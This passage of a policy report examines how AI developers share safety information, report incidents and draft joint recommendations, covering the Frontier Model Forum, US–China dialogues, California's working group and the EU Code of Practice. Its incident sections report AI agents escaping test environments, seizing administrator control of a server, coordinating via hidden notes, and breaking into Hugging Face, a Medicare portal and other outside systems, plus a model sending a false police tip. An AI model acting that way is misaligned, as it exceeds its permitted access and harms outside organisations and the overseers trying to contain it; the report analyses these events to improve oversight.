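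Finally, the rules should state what recipients may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security, including improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents, and training a model on synthetic data to close a known safety gap. Such limits are hard to enforce because an engineer who has read a report still knows what it said when she moves to another project.

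A list of permitted uses of a shared report doesn't oblige recipients to act on it. A convener could ask each recipient to acknowledge the report, check its own systems, and tell the sender within a week whether it found the same problem. The sender then gets information in return, and the group learns whether the problem is common.

### What the Forum has published about its use

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this information supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for cybersecurity and biology prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, known as "dual-use" prompts.

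Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic developed filters, called classifiers, that detect dangerous requests about nuclear topics. Other developers are receiving the method through the Forum. This is a good use of an exchange, since few companies could have tested such a filter against classified knowledge on their own.

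These accounts make it fairly clear that members share substantive information through the channel. They don't give the number of reports, show how evenly members contribute, or identify a flaw that one member fixed because of another's warning. The Forum has good reasons to keep the reports' contents secret, but it could publish the yearly number of reports without revealing them. The Forum is also supported by industry and is describing its own programme, so its claim that the first year's results are "promising" deserves some caution.

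### Why developers would rather receive than give

Suppose each of *n* members has one report. Sharing it gives each other member a benefit of *b* but leaves the sender worse off by *c*, through staff time, embarrassment and legal risk. If everyone shares, each member gains (*n* − 1)*b* − *c*. A member that withholds its report while the others share gains (*n* − 1)*b*. Withholding is therefore better for a member by *c*, whatever the others do.

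Suppose an exchange has six members, and each member that shares loses 3 while every other member gains 1. If everyone shares, each gains 2, but a member that withholds while the others share gains 5. If all six withhold for that reason, each gains nothing. Members that sign up with goodwill may therefore stop sharing later. The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out any benefit to the sender, such as advice on a fix.

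An exchange could encourage sharing by cutting off members that share nothing. In the example, a member that withholds would then get 0 instead of 5, so it would do better to share. However, the others can't easily tell a member that is hiding an incident from one that had no incidents in recent months. Cutting a developer off also leaves its models less safe, which may harm everyone else.

Defining events that a member must share, such as any case where an agent reaches a system outside its test, is better than setting a minimum number of reports. A minimum would be easy to check, but members could meet it with trivia. Meserole asked Congress to favour "signal rather than volume" for much the same reason. A named manager could sign a quarterly statement that the member has shared all required events or had none, since a false statement is more awkward to explain later than silence. The Forum's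 public descriptions of its voluntary agreement mention no minimum contribution, deadline or penalty.

Other rules lower *c*. Limits on how shared information is used reduce the commercial risk, and clear law reduces the legal risk. Meserole wanted guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information volunteered to an agency might become public.

The risk of sharing also depends on the kind of information. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, points out that companies already collaborate on security flaws, but a record of accidents can be used as evidence in a product-liability case. McGregor helps run the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, so he has seen many reports of both kinds. If he is right, an exchange will tend to receive many reports of jailbreaks and too few of accidents. The Forum's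 published examples fit this pattern, though it may have chosen examples that were safe to mention. An agent escaping from a test is largely an accident, so the rules should make reporting accidents especially low-risk.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's issue brief covers incident response (containing an incident and recovering from it) as well as the sharing and reporting distinguished earlier. It compares the three roughly as follows.

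| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

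The Forum wants near-misses and other early signals to be shared voluntarily, because a law requiring a report of every anomaly would make the serious ones hard to spot. It also warns against exchanges in which taking part triggers a duty to report, because members would share less. An authority that receives reports may still lack the staff to act on them.

This is sensible advice, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to report, and they gain from narrow definitions. If the law leaves the reporting of near-misses voluntary and developers don't report them, nobody outside the company hears about them.

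The table is also weak on notifying victims. An organisation attacked by an agent is neither a member of the exchange nor a regulator, and it appears only under response, which the developer leads. In several 2026 incidents, victims received notice late.

The Forum presented its distinction at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, two days after publishing the brief. The workshop added a second way of sorting incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and another for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, with separate guidance planned for each. An escaped agent is hard to classify this way. Its developer would see a malfunction, and the paper's list of examples includes "reward hacking", in which a model scores well by cheating at its task. The organisation it breaks into would see a cybersecurity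 attack, so the two companies might follow different guidance for the same event.

In his slides, McGregor counted about 23 bodies involved in incident reporting and 19 sector groups that exchange information on cyber threats, along with many others. This supports Meserole's request that policymakers improve existing channels before building new ones.

The day was better suited to this sort of comparison than to disclosing a live problem. A Hugging Face researcher sat on a one-hour panel about who is responsible for what when AI agents cause incidents. The day before, an agent in an OpenAI training run had used someone's exposed access token to search Hugging Face for a missing file. The published programme lists no speaker from OpenAI.

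### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 lets readers work out who could have warned whom. On 12 May an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden access.

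On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

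Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind it when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI didn't know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on an OpenAI conference talk to describe how OpenAI found out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI went public the next day.

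A voluntary exchange might have helped in late May. If the internal team had described the message board to its counterparts at other developers, they could have searched their own logs. Anthropic did not check until after the break-in, when its review found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from badly configured tests and entered real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

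But the information first had to reach OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI says that in early July, about six weeks after a team had seen the message board, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the board's importance. If senior managers had run the channel, they would have had nothing to report. This is a good argument for letting technical staff send a short warning without senior approval.

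An exchange probably could not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, but no other member could have made it do so or stop the test. When OpenAI fixed the first flaw, the agents found another within days.

An information exchange could have helped more in mid-July, when Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in but didn't know who was responsible. If Hugging Face had been able to use a shared channel to ask every developer to check its outgoing traffic, it and OpenAI might have connected the incidents in less than four days. The break-in was over by then, but according to Willison's timeline, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

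When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Members of an exchange could agree in advance on a contact at each developer who can verify that a requester is a victim and lift the block.

### The Medicare case and other late notices

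In Australia, a developer delayed telling the government about an incident it already knew about. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare statistics portal in June, the company knew in August, and the government heard in September. OpenAI has apologised for both the access and the late notice, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). OpenAI also offered technical support and a taskforce on incident reporting.

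Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI, alerted the Canadian government on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada months earlier, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The attempts apparently failed, and Transluce could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

| Affected organisation | Agents acted | Developer knew | Organisation was told |
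|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Australian government (Medicare) | June | August | September |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Not established | 28 September, by Transluce |

An exchange among developers would have done little for the Australian government, which was not a member of one. If OpenAI had told five competitors in August, they might have improved their tests while the portal's owner still knew nothing. Members should therefore have to tell the affected organisation before the exchange. A voluntary rule would still rely on developers to follow it, so Australia is planning a legal duty.

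OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that disclosure had been slower than the company would have liked. He said the company was weighing transparency against the need to understand a huge volume of agent logs and work with the affected organisations. The Forum also warns that short deadlines that assume a finished analysis can produce unreliable reports. Both concerns apply to the full account, but a first notice needs to give only the system, the dates and the credentials to revoke. The developer can correct it later.

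The Canadian case suggests that outside researchers should also be able to submit reports. Victims should be able to as well, because an exchange that accepts reports only from developers will omit anything the developers have missed. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, for example, is the research organisation's own account of agents that probed its website and impersonated staff during another company's evaluation in October 2026.

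### Exchanges between rivals: the United States and China

Chinese and American experts have much less reason to trust one another than members of the Forum do. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives guidance for meetings between the two countries' experts. It focuses on meetings of technical experts who do not represent their governments, which diplomats call "track II" dialogues.

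Organisers are advised to keep confidential who said what, and perhaps who attended. A secret guest list helps some people attend and speak freely, but makes the meeting less credible to outsiders, so organisers might publish only some of the names. Funding should come from a source that neither side considers partisan, and the location should be fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Inviting people from other countries may make the event feel less like a contest between the two sides.

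Participants also need to understand the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise, a scientist who argues for caution may appear dishonest if her employer does the opposite. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average, which may limit what they can say. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met during the Cold War, had a similar imbalance between Soviet and American participants.

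The guidance focuses particularly on information that should not spread. Experts who discuss safety may reveal how to build more powerful systems, so Guest and colleagues suggest avoiding technical specifics and concentrating on conceptual questions. However, participants won't learn how to close a hole in a test environment from a conceptual discussion. Guest and colleagues also advise against dwelling on military uses, because doing so encourages people to think about competition.

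After the meeting, organisers can publish a short summary, or readout. If it states that experts in both countries are worried about the same risk, each side has less reason to assume that the other will ignore that risk. The wording needs care because a readout that begins "participants agreed" turns an exchange into joint advice. This guidance is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it against measured results. It draws on earlier diplomacy and its authors' experience, and predates the agent incidents by nearly three years.

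Official talks have the opposite problem, since the participants represent governments but may not understand the models. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. CAISI, the American centre that tests frontier models, cannot control their release, while agencies with more power know less about testing. Mostly diplomats and security staff attended the first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, and the channel did not continue after the change of US administration. The only concrete understanding between the two governments came later in 2024, when their presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

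Beijing announced a new dialogue after the May 2026 summit. On 25 September, after the US and Chinese presidents met again, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

The incident channel is the more concrete of the two, and it needs the same rules as any other exchange about which events trigger a message, who answers, and what the recipient may pass on. Asia Society expects misuse of biological, nuclear and similar materials to be the easiest early subject, since neither government wants those capabilities to spread. Cyber operations are much more sensitive because each side suspects the other of hacking. But the incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents hacking, so the two governments may have to use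 the channel for the hardest subject first.

### Mere talk, and signs of failure

An information exchange can be useful even if nobody has to act on the reports, because a developer that learns of a flaw in its own tests can fix it alone. The best evidence from 2026 is Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face break-in, which uncovered three intrusions although no agreement required it. However, the review followed a public disclosure, so it shows the value of the information more than the value of a private forum. Sharing information is not enough for problems that need joint action, such as slowing development.

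The intermediary can check whether an exchange is useful by recording when a member learned of each event and when it told the others. One sign of failure is that most items have already appeared in the press. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that one of its models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, according to the Associated Press. An exchange that first heard of it on the day of the disclosure would have been 83 days late.

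One-way flow is harder to detect. Counting each member's reports can mislead, because a developer that runs more tests will properly have more to report. It is more useful to check, for every incident that becomes public, whether the member reported it to the exchange first. OpenAI made this easier in September when it disclosed six more cases and promised regular reports (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). If a member's incidents keep becoming public without having been reported to the exchange, the other members have good reason to ask why.

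The most serious sign of trouble is that members begin to treat meetings as a substitute for decisions. A manager worried about a test may feel she has dealt with the problem once she has raised it with other companies, even though the test continues. The exchange cannot stop the test, but its chair can ask who at her company will decide whether to stop it, and by what date. If she cannot name anyone, the chair should call the company's senior management that day.

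## Producing recommendations

A recommendation-setting group has to give a developer or a government advice it can use, even if its members disagree. It can do so without persuading every member because nobody has to follow its advice. Suppose ten experts have compared notes on test agents. Eight want someone outside the company to test the emergency shutdown before an agent gets live internet access, while two think the developer's own staff can do it. A forum that only exchanges information would stop there, but a recommendation-setting group could still recommend an outside test.

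### From disagreement to advice

The group's written instructions, or *charge*, should tell it what to advise on, for whom and by when. A broad charge can cause confusion later. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to help the state develop an approach to generative AI. The scholars interpreted this mainly as a question about frontier models, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Commenters on the draft report were often unsure of its scope and purpose.

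Members should know the subject and preferably have nothing to gain from a particular answer. Before they start, the convener should settle who writes the text and who can change it once the group has finished. If the chair learns only at the end that the sponsor's press office will edit the findings, they will have little bargaining power left.

The group then needs a rule for judging evidence. Peer review is too slow to be the only test in frontier AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says the International AI Safety Report instead judged sources by their originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Members who disagree can also ask what evidence would change their minds. In the shutdown dispute, that evidence might be a record of faults that outsiders found after a company's own staff had passed the system. If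 nobody has such a record, the group can recommend that developers keep one.

Next, the group publishes a draft, asks for comments, and explains which ones it accepted. It should also record any remaining dissent, with reasons. The ten experts might write that every developer should test the shutdown before giving an agent live access, and that eight of them want an outsider to run the test. The other two could add that outside testers would delay routine work, and that they would reconsider if internal tests missed serious faults. A developer can act on this text even though the group disagreed about who should run the test.

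Finally, a named person should have to respond to the advice by a fixed date, saying what they accept, what they reject and why. The convener should get a promise to respond before the work begins, because an official who has already seen unwelcome advice has less reason to make one.

### An agreed text or independent chairs

If all members must agree on a text, each can defend it afterwards, and their organisations may find it harder to disown. But any member can also insist on removing a sentence, so the text will tend to lose its most specific advice, which somebody is most likely to object to.

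Independent chairs who consult widely and then write the text themselves can keep a sentence that a powerful party dislikes, and they can finish on time. But readers have to trust the chairs' account of what they heard, and whoever spends the most time with the chairs may have the most influence. The participants have not approved the result, so nobody should present it as their common view.

Having the chairs write the text seems better when the recipient needs clear advice soon and has the power to act on it. A text agreed by the members is worth the extra effort when they will have to carry out the advice themselves. As a compromise, the chairs can write the text and members can attach signed dissents.

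### California's working group

Newsom made his request as he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety. The co-leads were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), they promised a draft in early 2025 and a final report by the summer, for the governor and legislature to consider. They kept to this timetable, publishing the draft in March and the final version on 17 June 2025.

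The report has 23 authors and names 24 reviewers of the draft, mostly academics. None of the reviewers is listed as working for a frontier developer. More than 60 outside submissions followed, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society.

The group's advice on thresholds shows how comments can change a recommendation. Policymakers often decide which models a rule covers by the amount of computation used in training. Some commenters called such thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, though all accepted that they had serious flaws. In the final report, Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their criticism. They said policymakers shouldn't rely on training computation alone, but that it may work as a low-effort first filter for deciding which developers need a closer look. Legislators can use this advice without settling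 the wider disagreement over thresholds.

The group took no position on any bill. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The group had recommended measures of all three types. This is good evidence that its advice was usable, but weaker evidence that the advice caused the law, because SB 1047 had contained similar provisions. The legislature also departed from the advice when it singled out large developers partly by annual revenue, since the group had cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size.

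### The International AI Safety Report

The UK-commissioned scientific report on advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report, had a single chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government set the procedures and gave him full editorial control, according to Pouget and colleagues. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and dissent, but they could not block the text. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, which came out in early 2025, about 15 months after the UK commissioned the report.

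Ireland's representative used the right to dissent in the interim edition, expressing concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". Printing this was better than hiding it, but readers can't tell from a complaint about tone which finding the dissenter would change. A chair could ask each dissenter to name the passage they object to and propose other wording.

The report summarises evidence without recommending a particular policy, so it is more an input to advice than advice itself. The chair could draw only on published sources and had no procedure for receiving confidential company data or views from the public. This is a serious limitation because developers hold much of the newest evidence in the field.

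The report has nevertheless been influential. Another edition followed in 2026, and the California group took its account of AI's capabilities and risks directly from the first full edition. The two groups also overlapped. Bengio reviewed the California draft, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, was also an author of the international report. Agreement between the two documents therefore doesn't independently confirm either one.

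### The NIST consortium and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

NIST's consortium is a standing pool of contributors. It began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and had more than 290 members by that December, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. Members worked on five subjects: synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), model safety and security, and managing the risks of generative AI. Their presentations at the first in-person meeting included findings on a voluntary template for reporting how an organisation manages risk.

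In May 2026, NIST renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widened its scope. Its subjects now include agriculture, energy, healthcare, law enforcement, chemical and biological risks, evaluation methods and the monitoring of released models, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). Organisations can apply at any time and pay nothing to join, but those NIST selects must normally sign a research agreement. NIST decides who may join any separate work on national security.

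The consortium still works on safety, although the word is no longer in its name. A developer with a question about test agents could still find the right colleagues there, but would now have to look among people working on farming and medical AI. The consortium's influence is hard to measure because NIST writes the guidance that consortium members inform. For example, a task group gave feedback on the ten practices of October 2026, but the practices do not show what NIST would have written without that feedback.

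An arrangement like this has to take account of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally covers only groups that an agency sets up or controls and that give it collective advice. According to EPA's guide, the Act also applies only if at least one member comes from outside the federal government, not counting state, tribal or local officials. If NIST forms a committee of six engineers and asks them for a joint recommendation on testing a shutdown, it probably needs to follow the Act.

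Besides balancing the members' viewpoints, the agency must then write a charter and appoint a federal officer to manage the committee. It has to announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, 15 days ahead, open them to the public, accept comments and keep minutes. EPA argues that most of this is good practice anyway. Openness is difficult for frontier AI because a public meeting is a poor place to describe an unfixed flaw. The Act lets agencies close meetings on limited grounds, but an agency should get legal advice before it promises anyone confidentiality. California's group did not face this problem because it advised a state governor.

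### How independent chairs drafted the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, which people can use for many different tasks. Legislators introduced this concept late and left the duties rather unspecific. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act provided for a code of practice because formal standards would have taken too long to fill in the detail. The resulting Code resembles a recommendation in that independent experts wrote it after a wide consultation, and an agreement in that companies then chose whether to sign it.

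The European Commission, the EU's executive, ran the process through its AI Office. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, chosen partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the other three on technical safeguards, company governance and identifying severe risks.

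| Date | Step | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Call for participants and public consultation | 427 |
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary, online, with nearly 1,000 people | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with two weeks for comments | 354 |
| December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March | |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline, which the drafters missed | |
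| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties begin to apply | |

The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. The final text was nearly ten weeks late, but it came a little over nine months after the first plenary, which is fast for a document of this kind. Companies then had just over three weeks to study it before their legal duties began.

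### How the AI Act gives the Code weight

The Code describes one way to meet the duties in the Act and creates none of its own. It gained legal significance when the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was adequate for this purpose. A signatory can now follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show compliance in some other way, which will probably take more work.

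During the first year, the AI Office would also treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment at once. From 2 August 2026, the Commission could enforce the duties with fines, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission told prospective participants that it kept two further powers (European Commission, 2024). It could give the Code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. It could also write common rules itself if the Code proved inadequate. Both powers should have made refusal less attractive, since a company could not escape regulation by letting the Code fail.

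The Code is also meant to be temporary. Once the EU has a suitable *harmonised standard*, a formal European standard that supports a law, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with that law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, such standards are expected in August 2027 or later. Until then, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Two years is a long time for a text about frontier models, so whether the Code stays current depends largely on whether the office uses its power to update it sooner.

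### Who signed

The final Code has three chapters. Two of them, Transparency and Copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, Safety and Security, applies only to the few providers whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

When the European Commission announced the list of signatories on 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. At least one company, Accexible, was on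 an April 2026 copy of the list but not on the September one. The Commission cautions that some signatures take time to appear, so the total is approximate.

Which companies signed matters more than how many. Many signatories are small companies with no frontier model, so the safety chapter has little practical importance for them. Among the large American developers, Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have not signed either. The Code therefore has the support of most leading Western developers, but it lacks some of the companies whose models are easiest for others to copy and modify. The list of signatories also does not show whether they comply with the Code.

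Letting xAI sign only one chapter was probably sensible. If the Code had been a single text to accept or reject, xAI might have refused to sign the safety commitments because of a dispute over copyright. The disadvantage is that companies can choose the parts that are least burdensome for them.

### Complaints about access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, investigated the drafting in April 2025. They found that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while about 350 other organisations had only crowded online meetings. Participants in those meetings could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions through an app and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the office had promised to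 share minutes of the provider workshops with everyone, but participants told the investigators they never received any.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in protest. Others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them.

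Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's invitation, which offered providers special workshops in addition to their places in the plenary. A better defence would be that providers know the models and would have to apply the Code. Under the Act itself, the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process" (quoted in MediaLaws, *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*).

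Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. They did have far more seats, but a seat in a meeting of a thousand muted participants gives much less influence than one in a small workshop.

Showing that access changed the text is harder. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list, and the drafters did so in the third draft. This fits the investigators' claim of influence, but the chairs may have had their own reasons, and the investigators wrote before the final text existed.

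In June 2025, a former Commission official and a policy researcher made the more serious allegation that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). They also argued that the Commission had begun to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed, so a company could win changes by threatening not to sign.

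This problem comes from the hybrid design. No company could veto the chairs' wording, but each could refuse to sign the finished text, so the bargaining needed for an agreement still took place, out of sight of most participants. Nemitz and Oueslati wanted the Commission to adopt a strict Code, without the companies' signatures if necessary. That would have removed the companies' leverage, but it would also have lost their promise to cooperate.

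Critics also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. All three firms had business ties to large model providers, including a Microsoft partnership and corporate membership fees. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions. A professor of public management told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. But insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, and inconvenient comments can easily be left out when 1,600 submissions are condensed.

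Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. A small charity with one person following the Code could do little with a long technical draft in two weeks, even if the chairs showed no favouritism.

Another convener could avoid some of this with little effort. It could send each draft to everyone at the same time, publish minutes within a week of every meeting between the drafters and an interested party, and keep a public log of who asked for each major change. Companies could still meet the drafters, but other participants could see what the companies asked for and reply in time.

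### The four cases compared

| | California working group | International AI Safety Report | NIST consortium | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Three co-leads and invited scholars | A chair with full editorial control, and expert writers | NIST, with contributions from members | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Participants | 23 authors, 24 named reviewers, over 60 submissions | 96 experts, including a panel from 30 countries | Over 290 member organisations in 2024 | Over 1,400 people, 1,600 submissions |
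| Time taken | Just under 9 months | 6 months to the interim edition, about 15 to the full one | Permanent since February 2024 | Just over 9 months from the first plenary |
| Addressee | Governor and legislature | Governments at AI summits | NIST | AI Office and AI Board, then model providers |
| What followed | A state law with similar measures | A new edition; the California group relied on it | Feedback on NIST's guidance; a wider scope in 2026 | Official approval and signatures from most leading Western developers |

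California and the EU took almost the same amount of time, although the EU received more than 20 times as many written comments. A large consultation doesn't have to slow a process down much if a small group can decide what to do with the comments, but each comment may get less attention.

The two processes with the clearest results each advised an authority that was already considering or applying a law. The International AI Safety Report had more prestige than either, but no government had to decide anything when it was published. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and lawmakers may commission advice when they already intend to act.

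None of the four required every participant to approve the text, so they cannot show whether an agreed text would have been better. The best-known example for that comparison comes from climate science.

### The proposal that NeurIPS lead scientific consensus

Bommasani thinks that AI research produces plenty of evidence and that the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but that nobody forms a consensus about what it means. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, should take on this task. He argues that it has the reputation to speak for AI scientists and that more of them attend it than any rival event. He finds the governments' AI summits too political and too superficial for the task.

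One proposed model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors, considering expertise, geography, gender and discipline. The authors meet repeatedly in three working groups and try to agree by argument, without voting. When they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in fixed terms tied to numerical probabilities, so "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. They can also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

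When governments edit the summary for policymakers, the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Governments will find it hard to disown the summary later because they approved it.

Bommasani suggests starting with inexpensive trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after. His possible subjects include which evaluations to trust and how to set regulatory thresholds. Policymakers need answers to both questions, which depend heavily on technical knowledge.

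He expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy and that its scope has always expanded. He expects others to say that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and that people with opposed views can still agree on better measurements or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty.

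The second reply is persuasive for narrow technical questions but weaker for the most severe risks. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and plays down extreme ones. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks, so a NeurIPS statement might be sound on benchmarks but barely cover loss of control, and a hurried official could wrongly take that as reassurance.

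NeurIPS would also find it difficult to be independent of AI companies, because they provide much of its funding and their staff are prominent among its attendees and leaders. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers can manage this. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, which would be harder to do with a decision about a regulatory threshold because almost every industry researcher has an interest in where it falls.

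The proposal also has no designated recipient for its recommendations. Governments commission the IPCC's reports, but nobody has asked NeurIPS for advice. The AI Act may offer a solution. It requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and the AI Office has to interpret that phrase. If the office asked a NeurIPS working group which evaluations qualify, and promised to publish a reply, the trial would have a specific question to answer and a recipient with a reason to care about the answer.

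### Signs of failure

A group's members should be able to say who will respond to their recommendations. "Policymakers" and "the AI community" are too broad, because neither can send a reply. If the responsible official leaves or loses interest halfway through, the chair should find a replacement before the group writes any more. Otherwise the members may spend months on a report that no one will respond to.

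Vague wording is harder for a forum's members to notice, because they feel they are making progress when objections stop. In the EU Code's third draft, a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. Such phrases can be justified when nobody knows what is achievable, but they let a company and its critics interpret the same sentence differently. California's advice that thresholds should match the purpose of a regulation has a similar weakness, since hardly anyone would disagree with it. Its advice not to rely on training computation alone is better, because a legislator can tell whether a bill follows it.

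A chair can check a recommendation's wording by giving it to two engineers who did not take part, along with a description of a planned test, and asking each whether the test complies. If they disagree, the group needs to revise the wording.

Advice that leaves out dissent can look stronger than it is. The California group summarised the criticisms it received, which many groups don't do, and said it held different views on many of them. But the summary names no critics and mostly doesn't explain why the group rejected particular points. A legislator who later hears one of these objections from a lobbyist won't know whether the experts had a good answer to it.

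Dissenters sometimes stay silent because they are tired or want to be invited back. Before publication, the chair can ask each member privately which recommendation they would remove. If several name the same one, the group should reopen it or print their reasons beside it. The group should also offer a page in the report to any member who walks out, since journalists will probably ask why they left anyway.

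## Reaching an agreement

Suppose six developers all think the recommendation that an outsider should test an agent's emergency shutdown before the agent gets live internet access is sensible. But the test delays a release by several weeks, and none of them wants to be the only one waiting, so they need a text that they all sign.

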